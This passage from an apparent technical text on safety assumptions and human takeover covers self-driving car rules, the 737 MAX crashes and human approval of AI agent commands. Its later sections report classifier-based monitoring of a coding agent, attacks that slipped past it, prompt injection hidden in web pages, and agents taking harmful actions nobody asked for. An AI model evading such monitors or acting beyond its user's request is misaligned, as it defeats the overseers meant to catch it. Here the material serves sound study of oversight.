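The calculation for the bank took the agent's behaviour as given. Chatterjee and colleagues instead start with a guarantee that no component could meet in an unrestricted environment, and compute an assumption that makes it achievable. They treat the problem as a game in which the component and the environment take turns. Their algorithm first marks every state from which the two could still fulfil the guarantee if they cooperated. It then forbids each environment move that leaves the marked states, because after such a move the two could no longer fulfil the guarantee even by cooperating. There is always exactly one smallest set of forbidden moves that does this without restricting the component, and a computer can find it quickly.

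If the guarantee is that something will eventually happen, the environment must also not avoid certain moves forever. Finding the smallest set of such moves is NP-hard, so it may take impractically long for large systems. The algorithm instead removes moves from the assumption one at a time until every remaining move is necessary.

One of their examples is a circuit that receives requests and cancellations. It must eventually grant every request, but it must not issue a grant immediately after a cancellation or another grant. If the environment cancels at every step, the circuit can never grant anything. Assuming that the environment never cancels would solve this, but a circuit built on that assumption could ignore cancellations. A better assumption is that each request is eventually followed by a step without a cancellation. This step must come after the one in which the request arrives,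 because a circuit that must produce its output before reading its input could otherwise miss the opportunity. The algorithm produced an assumption so intricate that the researchers could not write it as a formula in their logic and drew a diagram instead.

There may also be no single weakest assumption, because a condition can be too weak for any component to work with. Suppose the refund agent must pay foreign customers at the day's exchange rate and can get the rate from two services. It can do this if it assumes that the first service is right, or if it assumes that the second is. If it assumes only that at least one is right, it does not know which rate to use when they differ. Chatterjee and colleagues prove the same point with two signals, either of which would be enough if the component knew which one was coming.

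These algorithms find out what would have to be true of the environment. Whether it is true depends on the bank.

### What drivers may assume about each other

The fullest attempt to write down assumptions about human behaviour concerns road traffic. No car can avoid every collision, because a car surrounded by others in the middle lane cannot stop them from driving into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, therefore proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules under which a self-driving car never causes an accident. They made the legal duty to take reasonable care precise through five rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. Hasuo (2022),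 in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as a contract in which each car may assume that the others follow the rules and must follow them itself.

For a car behind another in the same lane, the rule is a minimum distance:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b is the braking it will at least achieve afterwards, and B is the hardest braking of the front car. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the front car's stopping distance.

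Hasuo quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for a, b and B. If both cars travel at 25 m/s, or 90 km/h, the rear car covers 7.6 metres before braking and 81.9 metres while braking. The front car stops in 39.1 metres, so the safe distance is 50.4 metres.

Of the four fixed values, only B is an assumption about the other driver. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which brakes as required whenever the distance becomes unsafe will never hit the car in front, provided the car in front does not reverse or brake harder than B. If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s², the car behind needs a gap of 58.3 metres but has only 50.4. A larger B makes the assumption weaker and safer, but requires a longer gap. If B is unlimited, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and stay 89.5 metres back, and traffic can no longer flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues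 want regulators to set these values because they determine what drivers may assume about each other.

IEEE, an international engineering association, has turned the same idea into a standard, IEEE 2846, published in April 2022. It defines a minimum set of assumptions that designers of self-driving cars must consider (IEEE, 2022). IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) introduces the idea with a pedestrian beside the road, who could jump in front of a car at any moment, although no driver plans for that. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) explains the method. For each scenario, designers list the movements that could bring another road user closer, and set a limit on each. When a self-driving car follows another car, the only such movement is the lead car's braking. For a pedestrian crossing the road, designers set limits on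 speed, acceleration and change of direction, among others. The limits should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, defined as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

Someone still has to choose the numbers in that definition. Certad and colleagues used the most extreme value observed for each movement in almost three hours of drone recordings on a German university campus. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the front vehicle was 2.01 m/s², apparently because nobody had to make an emergency stop. With 2.01 as B, the formula gives a safe distance of zero at 90 km/h, and at that distance a front car that braked at 8 m/s² would be hit. An observed maximum is a poor limit for rare behaviour, because the behaviour may not occur during the recording.

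IEEE (2026) lists a May 2026 amendment to the standard, which adds scenarios and types of road user, and a separate guide, IEEE 3321, from April 2025. According to a catalogue description, the guide covers how to choose the values, update them as a situation develops and validate the choice.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that human drivers break the rules. Hasuo concedes this but replies that RSS still helps decide who is liable, namely whoever broke them. That matters to manufacturers, who want to know the limits of their liability, but it doesn't protect the passengers. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS can also assign blame wrongly, because a car can be held responsible for departing from the prescribed response even when this helped other road users. The fifth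 rule may excuse a swerve that prevents a crash, but a departure can help other road users without preventing a crash.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) raise more practical problems in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a study supported by Intel, whose own test cars used RSS. They found that the formula compares only the places where the two cars come to rest, so it misses collisions on the way there, which can happen when the rear car has better brakes. With B at 2.01, their corrected version requires about half a metre instead of zero. They also point out that nobody knows how hard the car in front can brake, since owners fit better tyres and brakes, and that a boulder on the road can stop it faster than any brakes. At 25 m/s, their safe distances range from 1.4 metres to 727 metres for a car on ice behind one with excellent grip, so a single limit for all conditions would be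 either dangerous or useless.

One approach divides the conditions in which a car may drive into small regions, such as dry, flat motorway or icy hills, each with its own limits. A proof then covers each region, but the car may still misidentify the region it is in. The safety case therefore still rests on an assumption, but a thermometer and a map can help to check it, and it replaces a guess about all roads.

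More recently, *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) argues that contracts like RSS commit every manufacturer to one convention in advance, which is difficult to design and may exclude good future designs. It proposes that a regulator publish reference cars against which each manufacturer tests its own, but it also shows that two cars can pass such a test and still be unsafe together. Suppose, for illustration, that all cars drive at 20 m/s with gaps of 20 metres. The reference car reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s². Cars X and Y both react in 0.9 seconds, but X brakes at 8 m/s² and Y at 5. Each is safe directly in front of the reference car and directly behind it. But if Y follows X and X makes an emergency stop, X stops after 25 metres. With the 20-metre gap, Y has 45 metres in which to stop but needs 58, so it hits X.

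The proposed solution is a stricter test. Roughly, a new car must brake no harder than the hardest-braking reference car and stop no later than the slowest-stopping one. This is still a limit on braking, although it comes from reference cars instead of a rule, so some shared convention seems unavoidable.

IEEE 2846 guarantees less than RSS. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues note that it does not prescribe a conformity test or any behaviour for the self-driving car, and does not guarantee that two conforming cars are safe together. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) adds that it covers only movement and leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. Both descriptions are accurate, but a list of explicit limits still improves on "reasonable" because a critic can say which limit is wrong.

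The retailer can use the same method and have someone with the authority to do so set one limit for each dangerous quantity in each situation, but it cannot expect these limits to be as reliable as those for braking. Friction restricts how hard a car can brake, and drivers gain nothing from braking harder than others expect. False claims are profitable for the people who file them, and nothing comparable to friction restricts their number.

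### Four choices

For each assumption that passes the tests, the retailer can discharge it, redesign the system to remove the need for it, validate it, or accept it openly.

Discharging suits assumptions about the retailer's own software, such as A6 and the part of A2 that concerns the program.

Before starting a long programme of tests, it is worth considering whether a redesign could remove the assumption. If the agent decides at most 12,500 claims a day and leaves the rest until the next morning, its guarantee replaces A5, which was an assumption about customers. The drawback is that on a day with 15,000 claims, 2,500 customers wait longer. A8 is unnecessary if the agent returns money only by cancelling the original card payment, because the bank then has nothing to reverse. However, the retailer must rely on the card network to record the cancellation. Engineers can sometimes remove an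 assumption about an AI agent in a similar way, by isolating the agent from whatever it could harm.

Validation is for assumptions that matter, are hard to prove, and cannot be eliminated by changing the design, such as A1 and A7. The evidence goes out of date, so each result needs an expiry date.

For some remaining assumptions, the evidence is weak and a redesign would cost too much. For example, the retailer could refuse all claims from AI agents, but it would lose the customers who use them. A named person at the retailer can instead accept A4 for a stated period, provided that everyone who relies on G1 knows about it. Without a record of this decision, nobody can tell whether the retailer accepted the assumption or overlooked the problem.

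### The register

An assumption register brings these decisions together. The retailer's, for April to June, might look like this:

| Assumption | Choice | What would show it false | Owner | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: at most 2% of the claims decided on any day are false | validate | investigators find more among a day's claims | fraud investigators | staff check more claims |
| A2: the policy service returns the limits in force | discharge for the program, validate for the staff who enter limits | its answer differs from the published limits | finance department | agent stops paying until they match |
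| A3: with earlier claims on the screen, the approver refuses every unjustified refund above 200 euros | validate | the approver accepts an invented claim | head of customer service | a second person reviews large refunds |
| A4: customers' AI agents report purchases truthfully | accept until 30 June, watch a proxy | returned goods contradict a report | finance director | staff decide claims from AI agents |
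| A5: at most 12,500 claims need a decision in a day | redesign | no longer assumed | engineers | extra claims wait a day |
| A6: the approver can see the customer's earlier claims | discharge | a test customer's history is missing | engineers | large refunds wait |
| A7: the check lets through at most 20% of false claims that people write | validate | the agent paid more than 20% of those found in random samples | engineers | staff check more claims |
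| A8: the bank does not reverse a payment after approval | redesign | no longer assumed | finance department | finance reclaims the money |

The register includes A4 only through a proxy, a quantity the retailer can measure in place of one it cannot. Nobody at the retailer sees the condition of goods when they arrive at a customer's home, but each month the retailer can choose 200 claims from AI agents at random, ask for the goods back and compare them with the reports. The proxy assumption is that no returned item contradicts its report.

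This proxy misses several kinds of lie. A customer can break an intact phone before returning it, and a parcel falsely reported as never delivered will not be returned. The damage may also be real but have happened at the customer's home. The sample includes only AI agents that identify themselves, so it misses any that fill in the ordinary web form and look like people. The proxy can also fail when A4 holds in the sense intended, if an honest AI agent passes on a customer's lie. The finance director should see these limitations next to the monthly result, because 200 matching items are weaker evidence than they appear.

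A3 is the easiest entry to refute. G2 allows no unjustified large refunds, so A3 has to hold in every case, and a single invented claim that the approver accepts refutes it. Few people could go a whole quarter without making that mistake. The retailer will probably have to weaken G2, and to choose a realistic replacement it needs to know how often approvers make mistakes and why.

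## When the contract relies on a person to step in

The refund agent's A3 is a takeover assumption. In a takeover, a person takes control from an automated system or stops an action it proposes, as the approver does by refusing a refund. Contracts for cars, aircraft and AI agents often contain such an assumption because it lets engineers rely on a person for whatever their design cannot handle.

"The approver refuses unjustified refunds" sounds like a single condition, but it has at least six parts. The approver must be present, notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, have enough time, be able and authorized to act, and act correctly. Suppose a customer falsely claims 600 euros for a broken phone. Each part can fail even if the approver would have managed all the others:

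| Part | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Present | the approver is ill, and a rule in the software approves any case that has waited two days |
| Notices | the claim is the 55th of the day, and the approver clicks past it |
| Understands | the approver sees that the photograph looks odd but blames a cheap camera |
| Has time | checking the photograph takes five minutes, and the retailer expects a decision every minute |
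| Able and authorized | only a supervisor may refuse a regular customer, and the supervisor is away |
| Acts correctly | the approver means to refuse but selects the wrong case |

Let p₁ be the probability that the approver is present, p₂ the probability that an approver who is present notices the problem, and so on, each time assuming that the earlier parts have held. The takeover then succeeds with probability

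p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄ · p₅ · p₆.

If each of the six parts holds 95% of the time, the takeover succeeds only 74% of the time. For the takeover to succeed 95% of the time, each part has to hold about 99.1% of the time. Taking the six numbers from six different studies would also be a mistake. Rested staff in a quiet office may notice nearly every false claim, but that figure does not apply on the busiest day of the year, when time is also short.

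### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people after pilots did not respond to a fault as the manufacturer had assumed. The details here come from *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board.

The fault involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. One faulty sensor could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading was still too high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. To keep MCAS from moving it again, they had to use two other switches, which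 disconnect the stabilizer's motor.

Before certification Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS moved the stabilizer when it should not. Its assessment rested on four assumptions about pilots, which it used for all its models and which agreed with the guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator:

- Pilots readily recognize such a movement and can counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
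- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to reduce the force they feel on the controls.
- Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorized.

These four cover most parts of a takeover. The first is about noticing and understanding, the second ability, the third time, and the fourth acting correctly.

Boeing tested how pilots would respond by moving the stabilizer in a flight simulator at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and they felt the control column become heavier. Boeing wanted to study their response to the movement whatever its cause, so it did not simulate a cause. On the real flights, the cause was a wrong reading from one sensor. That reading also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the aircraft may be about to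 stall, and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Boeing had not tested whether pilots would recognize the stabilizer's movement amid these other warnings.

Boeing used the assessment to classify the hazard as "major", the second lowest of four classes, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The class determines how strict the equipment, procedure and training requirements are. Assuming that pilots would respond in time therefore also lowered the standard of evidence for the system they were supposed to correct. A contract author can easily make the same mistake. If the retailer reasons that false large claims are harmless because the approver will catch them, it will do little to check whether the approver does.

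Three crews faced the fault. The first, flying for the Indonesian airline Lion Air, landed safely. The stick shaker ran from take-off to the end of the flight, and the crew countered several automatic movements before noticing what the aircraft was doing. The captain disconnected the motor, reconnected it, saw the problem return almost at once, and disconnected it again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

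A different Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft next. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it each time with the switches on the control wheel, but not fully at the end. All 189 people on board died. The Ethiopian Airlines crew in March 2019 discussed the switches that disconnect the motor, and the flight data suggest they used them. By then the stabilizer was pushing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the column to fly level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder registered two brief uses of the electric trim, which suggests somebody had reconnected the motor. MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

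The first crew recovered, but they needed several movements to recognize the problem. Boeing had not assumed that response, so their recovery does not show that the assumption was reasonable. NTSB found that the responses on all three flights differed from each other and from the assumptions. Three flights are far too few to estimate how often pilots would cope, but the assumptions made no allowance for any crew that didn't. The report examined the process used to approve the assumptions, and manufacturers were still using that process. In its press release, NTSB (2019) stressed that the report does not analyse the actions of the accident pilots.

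The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said Boeing and other manufacturers should consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. The FAA should alert regulators abroad, set standards for cockpit displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action, and make such displays compulsory. It should also develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots, then write those methods into its rules. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already concluded in 2002 that nobody had a way to evaluate the probability of human error for a particular design.

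### What regulators have changed

The US Congress responded in 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 119(b) forbids the FAA to certify a new or amended design unless the manufacturer has made realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions (summarized in Abbott, 2021, *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities*). The ban takes effect only the day after the FAA issues the regulations the Act requires. In February 2021 the agency was just starting to review the literature on response times.

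In 2024 the FAA revised its rules for assessing the safety of aircraft systems. Its *System Safety Assessments* (2024) lists four NTSB recommendations that the new rule addresses, two from 1999, one from 2002 and one from 2014. It lists none of the seven from 2019. The 2014 recommendation does concern assumptions, and the guidance issued with the rule covers how manufacturers should identify and justify them when they use new technology. This guidance is useful but more general than the board's request for tested methods of predicting what pilots will do.

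The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has addressed the problem more directly by proposing a structured method for validating assumptions about flight crews. FlightGlobal reports that the method covers the mental steps by which a crew recognizes and diagnoses a failure. EASA's *Final Certification Memorandum CM-21.A-A-003* also gives manufacturers guidance on analysing reports from aircraft in service to find unsafe conditions that originate in human performance. This is partly to identify crews who behave differently from what the manufacturer assumed at certification, so the assumption can still be refuted while the aircraft is in service.

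The aircraft are changing too. In October 2026 the FAA certified the largest model, the MAX 10. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that this certification triggers new safety requirements across the MAX fleet. Under a 2022 US law, these include an additional, computed measurement of the nose angle and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings. Without requiring more of the pilots, the first change makes a false reading easier to detect, and the second removes a distraction that the simulator test had left out.

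### Taking over a car

Car makers grade their assumptions about drivers. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, defines controllability as the ability to avoid a specified harm "through the timely reactions of the driver". *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., 2026) describes its four classes, from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). In the standard, C1 means that at least 99% of drivers can usually avoid the harm, C2 that at least 90% can, and C3 that fewer than 90% can.

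Engineers combine the class with the severity of the harm and the likelihood of the situation to decide how rigorously they must develop the system. For a fault that could kill someone in an everyday driving situation, class C3 leads to level D, the strictest, while class C1 leads to level B, two levels lower. As with Boeing's "major" hazard, a favourable assumption about people reduces the work that goes into the machine. Shinde and colleagues note that the classes assume an attentive driver, and propose grading driverless cars instead on how reliably they can hand control to a backup system.

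Automation tends to make drivers less attentive, and many experiments have measured how quickly they can return to driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles about cars that drive themselves in some conditions and ask the driver to take over in others. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases, in which study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels 91 metres in 2.72 seconds and 660 metres in 19.79 seconds.

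A contract should not rely on the average takeover time, because most drivers respond fairly quickly but a minority take far longer. A car that allows only the average time leaves that minority without enough. Researchers often give drivers 7 seconds, but some of the studies in the review found this too short, and the times they recommend range from 5 to 15 seconds. Allowing much more time can also cause problems, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

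A driver who responds within the budget may still not have taken over successfully, because takeover time is measured only up to the first conscious movement, which may be the wrong one. Liang and colleagues estimate from the studies they list that the recommended budgets leave drivers an average of 6 seconds after that movement, more than twice the takeover time. An engineer who treats a takeover time of 2.65 seconds as the time a driver needs to avoid a crash leaves out most of the manoeuvre.

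The situation tested also limits what a result can support. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator experiment that varied both the hazard ahead and what drivers were doing before they took over. The hazard had more influence. Drivers reacted faster and more steadily to a crash blocking the road than to a pedestrian, while a conversation or a memory task had smaller effects on how they controlled the car. A takeover time measured with crashed cars is therefore weak evidence for an assumption about how quickly drivers take over when the hazard is a pedestrian.

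Most of these experiments begin with a takeover request, which alerts the driver to the problem. In a silent failure, the car misses a hazard without requesting a takeover. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers through six such failures in a simulator. Depending on the driver's group, the windscreen display outlined the objects the car had detected, drew its planned path, did both, or did neither. The only sign of a failure was a pedestrian without an outline or a planned path that led through a pedestrian. Outlining objects improved drivers' awareness of the situation most, and the displays appeared to improve takeovers by raising that awareness. Drawing the path increased drivers' trust most. A manufacturer that chose a display based on drivers' trust could therefore end up with one that helps them less in noticing a failure.

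United Nations Regulation 157 is an attempt to rely less on the driver. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. The system must monitor whether the driver is available, which requires at least two signs, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, in the last 30 seconds. When the system reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over, makes the signal more insistent within four seconds, and continues to drive in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the system may begin to stop the car, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the first signal, though a severe failure can justify stopping sooner. The rules require a check that the driver is present and allow for one who never responds, but no camera can confirm that a driver who does respond has understood the situation.

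Systems that require the driver to watch the road at all times have no such allowance. In 2024 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, closed an investigation into one of them, Tesla's Autopilot, after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of these, the front of the car struck another vehicle or an obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. Tesla had by then recalled about two million cars to add more warnings, and NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked. In October 2025 it began investigating another Tesla system, Full Self-Driving, after reports of cars running red lights. That investigation also covers whether drivers had enough warning to intervene, since a driver may notice the problem too late to act. Neither the first Autopilot investigation nor this one yields a failure rate for drivers, because nobody counts the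 times a driver took over and no crash followed.

### Approving what an AI agent does

People usually supervise AI agents by answering prompts. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. Like the refund approver, the user sees a long series of harmless requests with an occasional harmful one.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people stop dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers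 stopped the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which judges each command before it runs, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

Using a person to catch what the classifier misses would have stopped only 6 more commands than the classifier alone, for a total of 943. Those 6 were about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If the classifier's failures and people's failures had been unrelated, people would have stopped about 16. Apparently the commands that deceived the classifier were also harder for people to recognize. A contract author who multiplied the two failure rates would therefore have underestimated how often both fail, because multiplying them assumes that the failures are unrelated.

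Data from actual use are consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. That would be a sign of carelessness only if more than 3% of the commands deserved refusal, and most are probably routine. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. A more informative comparison is with the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, 39% of which users reject. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they show that the same people will read a request and disagree with it when it is about what they want and does not arrive every minute.

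Many users also opt out of reviewing commands. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. When they do this, they are no longer present to take over, and an assumption that "the user reviews every command" would be false before the agent had done anything.

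The 13.6% may not hold in other settings. The testers had no stake in the code, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Those who answered 50 prompts may also have differed from those who answered fewer, so fatigue might not explain the whole decline. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results a week before making the classifier the default for most individual and team customers. It did not report what share of harmless commands the classifier would have blocked. A second comparison covered real sessions that a safety system had already flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. That supports the experiment's result, but users had chosen their own mode, and another AI model graded the harm.

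Still, the result is bad enough to matter to the retailer. Suppose 30 unjustified claims above 200 euros reach the approver in a month. If the approver stops 13.6% of them, the retailer pays about 26. If the approver stops only 5%, as testers did late in a session, it pays 28 or 29. The approver will probably do better than this, since judging refunds is the approver's job and not an interruption to it. But G2 guarantees that no unjustified large refund is paid. Even an approver who stops each unjustified claim with 99% probability, independently of the others, would let at least one through in about a quarter of all months.

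The retailer also cannot replace the approver with a classifier and expect 89%. A well-written false claim looks just like a true one, unlike a command that deletes a database, which looks dangerous to anyone who reads it. The evidence that a claim is false is often outside the claim, in the customer's history or in a telephone call to the courier.

### Reasons to keep a person involved

The main argument for human approval is that the person knows things the system does not. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that agents built on language models need human approval because whether an action is right often depends on things the user never wrote down, such as which files matter. They argue that even a better model cannot recover information it was never given. They add that adding a second model to guard the first may not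 stop an attack, since instructions an attacker hides in a web page, for example, could mislead both.

Anthropic's tests lend some support to the second point. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. These attacks were much more malicious than what an agent would normally do, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower. But people who file false refund claims are also trying to get past a check, and they will repeat whatever works.

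Wang, Li and Tian also examined 21 agent systems in commercial use in April 2026. They found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was running, and that all 21 involved people in some way, if only by letting them set limits beforehand. They took this as evidence that companies had learned not to trust a model's judgment alone. That evidence is now weaker, because Anthropic made its classifier the default in August and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps. But Claude Code still goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

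The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Wang, Li and Tian concede that frequent prompts turn users into "OK-button machines", and one of their proposals is to let software filter out the clear cases and leave people the ones that need judgment. The refund approver would then see 10 doubtful claims a day with the customer's history attached, instead of 60 claims with nothing to distinguish them. The remaining claims would be harder, as the 116 commands were, so the retailer would have to measure the approver's performance again on those.

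Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, organizations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties correspond closely to understanding, ability and authority in the list of parts. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors the overseer must catch, so a company could satisfy the wording with an overseer who misses most of them.

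Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 applied to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and no later than August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Deciding a shop's refunds is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the retailer probably has no duty under Article 14. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation is more likely to affect it. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a refund of several thousand euros might have such an effect. Under guidelines from the data protection authorities, token human involvement does not count, and the person must have the authority and competence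 to change the decision. An approver who accepts everything without checking could therefore create a legal problem as well as a gap in the contract.

### How to test a takeover assumption

The retailer has decided to validate A3 by slipping invented claims into the approver's queue. The 737 MAX and the study of permission prompts suggest how to do this without overstating how well A3 holds.

The test should reproduce the cause of a problem and all its other effects. Suppose a database fails, and the policy service falls back on an old limit of 100 euros. The agent now sends the approver every claim above 100 euros, and the queue grows from 60 cases a day to 200. The failure also removes the customers' earlier claims from the approver's screen. If the engineers place one false claim in a quiet queue with the history intact, they are repeating Boeing's simulator test. They should stage the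 whole failure, starting with the faults identified in their hazard analysis, and then add the false claim. Abbott lists a similar recommendation from a US government committee that reviewed aircraft certification after the crashes. The committee recommended tests with several failures at once, flown by trained pilots who represent those expected to use the aircraft.

Choosing the participants deserves as much care as choosing the failures. The aviation industry considered it difficult enough to need separate guidance, which GAMA, an association of aircraft manufacturers, published as *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025). The guidance follows a call for the industry to define what different types of pilot, such as test pilots and regulators' pilots, should contribute to an evaluation, and what a representative crew would be. For the retailer,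 the right participants are the approvers, including the temporary worker who covers the holidays, rather than the engineers who built the approval screen or the head of customer service.

Each person should also work for as long as usual. If the false claim always comes in the first half hour, the test will measure the equivalent of the 17% and miss the 5%. The engineers should place the invented claims at random points in the day. Otherwise they cannot tell whether approvers do worse in the afternoon because they are tired or because the afternoon's claims are harder.

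The invented claims must be rare, because people look harder for something they expect to find. At 60 large claims a day over 20 working days, the approver sees 1,200 claims a month, of which 30, or 2.5%, are unjustified. Adding 10 invented ones raises the share to 3.3%, which nobody is likely to notice. Adding 200 would raise it to 16%, and the test would no longer measure how the approver performs under normal conditions. But at 10 a month, collecting 30 invented claims takes three months, and so small a sample leaves a wide margin of error. The retailer also has to block payment on the invented claims, as the researchers did with the dangerous commands.

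The retailer should tell staff that some claims are invented, but not which ones. Secret tests may be unlawful in some countries and are likely to lose employees' cooperation. Airport X-ray screeners, for example, know that software adds images of weapons to some of their scans. Knowing about the test may make staff more careful. If so, the retailer should keep using invented claims permanently, because the level of attention it measured may not last once they stop.

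The approver should accept justified claims as well as catch false ones. An approver who refused everything would catch every invented claim but leave honest customers unpaid, which is hazard H3. The retailer should therefore include some justified claims that look suspicious, such as a claim from a customer who really did break two phones in a month, and count how many the approver refuses.

When an approver misses a false claim, the retailer needs to find out which part of the takeover failed. The software can record whether the approver opened the customer's history and how long the decision took, and a short conversation with the approver can fill in the reasoning. Suppose that in the first round the approvers stop 21 of 30 invented claims. In five of the nine failures nobody opened the history, in three the approver saw the earlier claims and put them down to bad luck, and in one the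 approver clicked the wrong button. More training might help with the three misjudged claims. It would be better to address the unopened histories by showing the number of earlier claims at the top of the screen, and the wrong click by asking for confirmation.

Suppose the retailer makes these changes and repeats the test, and the approvers stop 27 of 30, or 90%, while refusing hardly any justified claims. It now has grounds for a promise that an approver can keep. Because 30 cases are few, it should assume less than it measured, and it also has to limit the number of false claims that arrive:

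- A3 (revised): with earlier claims on the screen, the approver refuses at least 70% of the month's unjustified refunds above 200 euros.
- A9: at most 30 unjustified claims above 200 euros reach the approver in a month.
- G2 (revised): at most 9 unjustified refunds above 200 euros are paid in a month.

If the finance department thinks 9 out of 30 (30%) is too many, it can add a second approver, extend the time limit or shorten the queue, and then test again. The result holds only for the approvers, screen and workload in the test, so the register should record all three beside the date, and the assumption should no longer count as valid if any of them changes.

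## Assumptions about other AI systems and about institutions

The retailer can test its approvers because it employs them and controls their queue, but it has no such access to the AI agents that file claims for customers. Its engineers could buy a phone, ask one of these agents to report it broken and see whether the agent lies, but the result would apply only to that agent and that request. The company that runs the agent can change the model at any time, and the next customer can give it different instructions. Assumption A4, that these agents report purchases truthfully, is about what they will choose to do, and the retailer can get much better evidence about what they are able to do.

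### What another party's agent can reach

A customer's agent can influence a refund only if something connects it to the refund. The retailer built most of these connections, so its engineers can list them and close the ones they do not want. That supports a new assumption:

- A10: customers' AI agents can affect a refund only through the claims they file.

Engineers can check A10 by examining who holds credentials for the payment system and the customer records. A10 holds whether agents are honest or dishonest, and it still holds after a company replaces its model. It cannot replace A4 in the calculation for G1, because false claims also satisfy A10. A claim can also contain text written to mislead the language model that reads it. But engineers can use A10 to decide where to put their checks.

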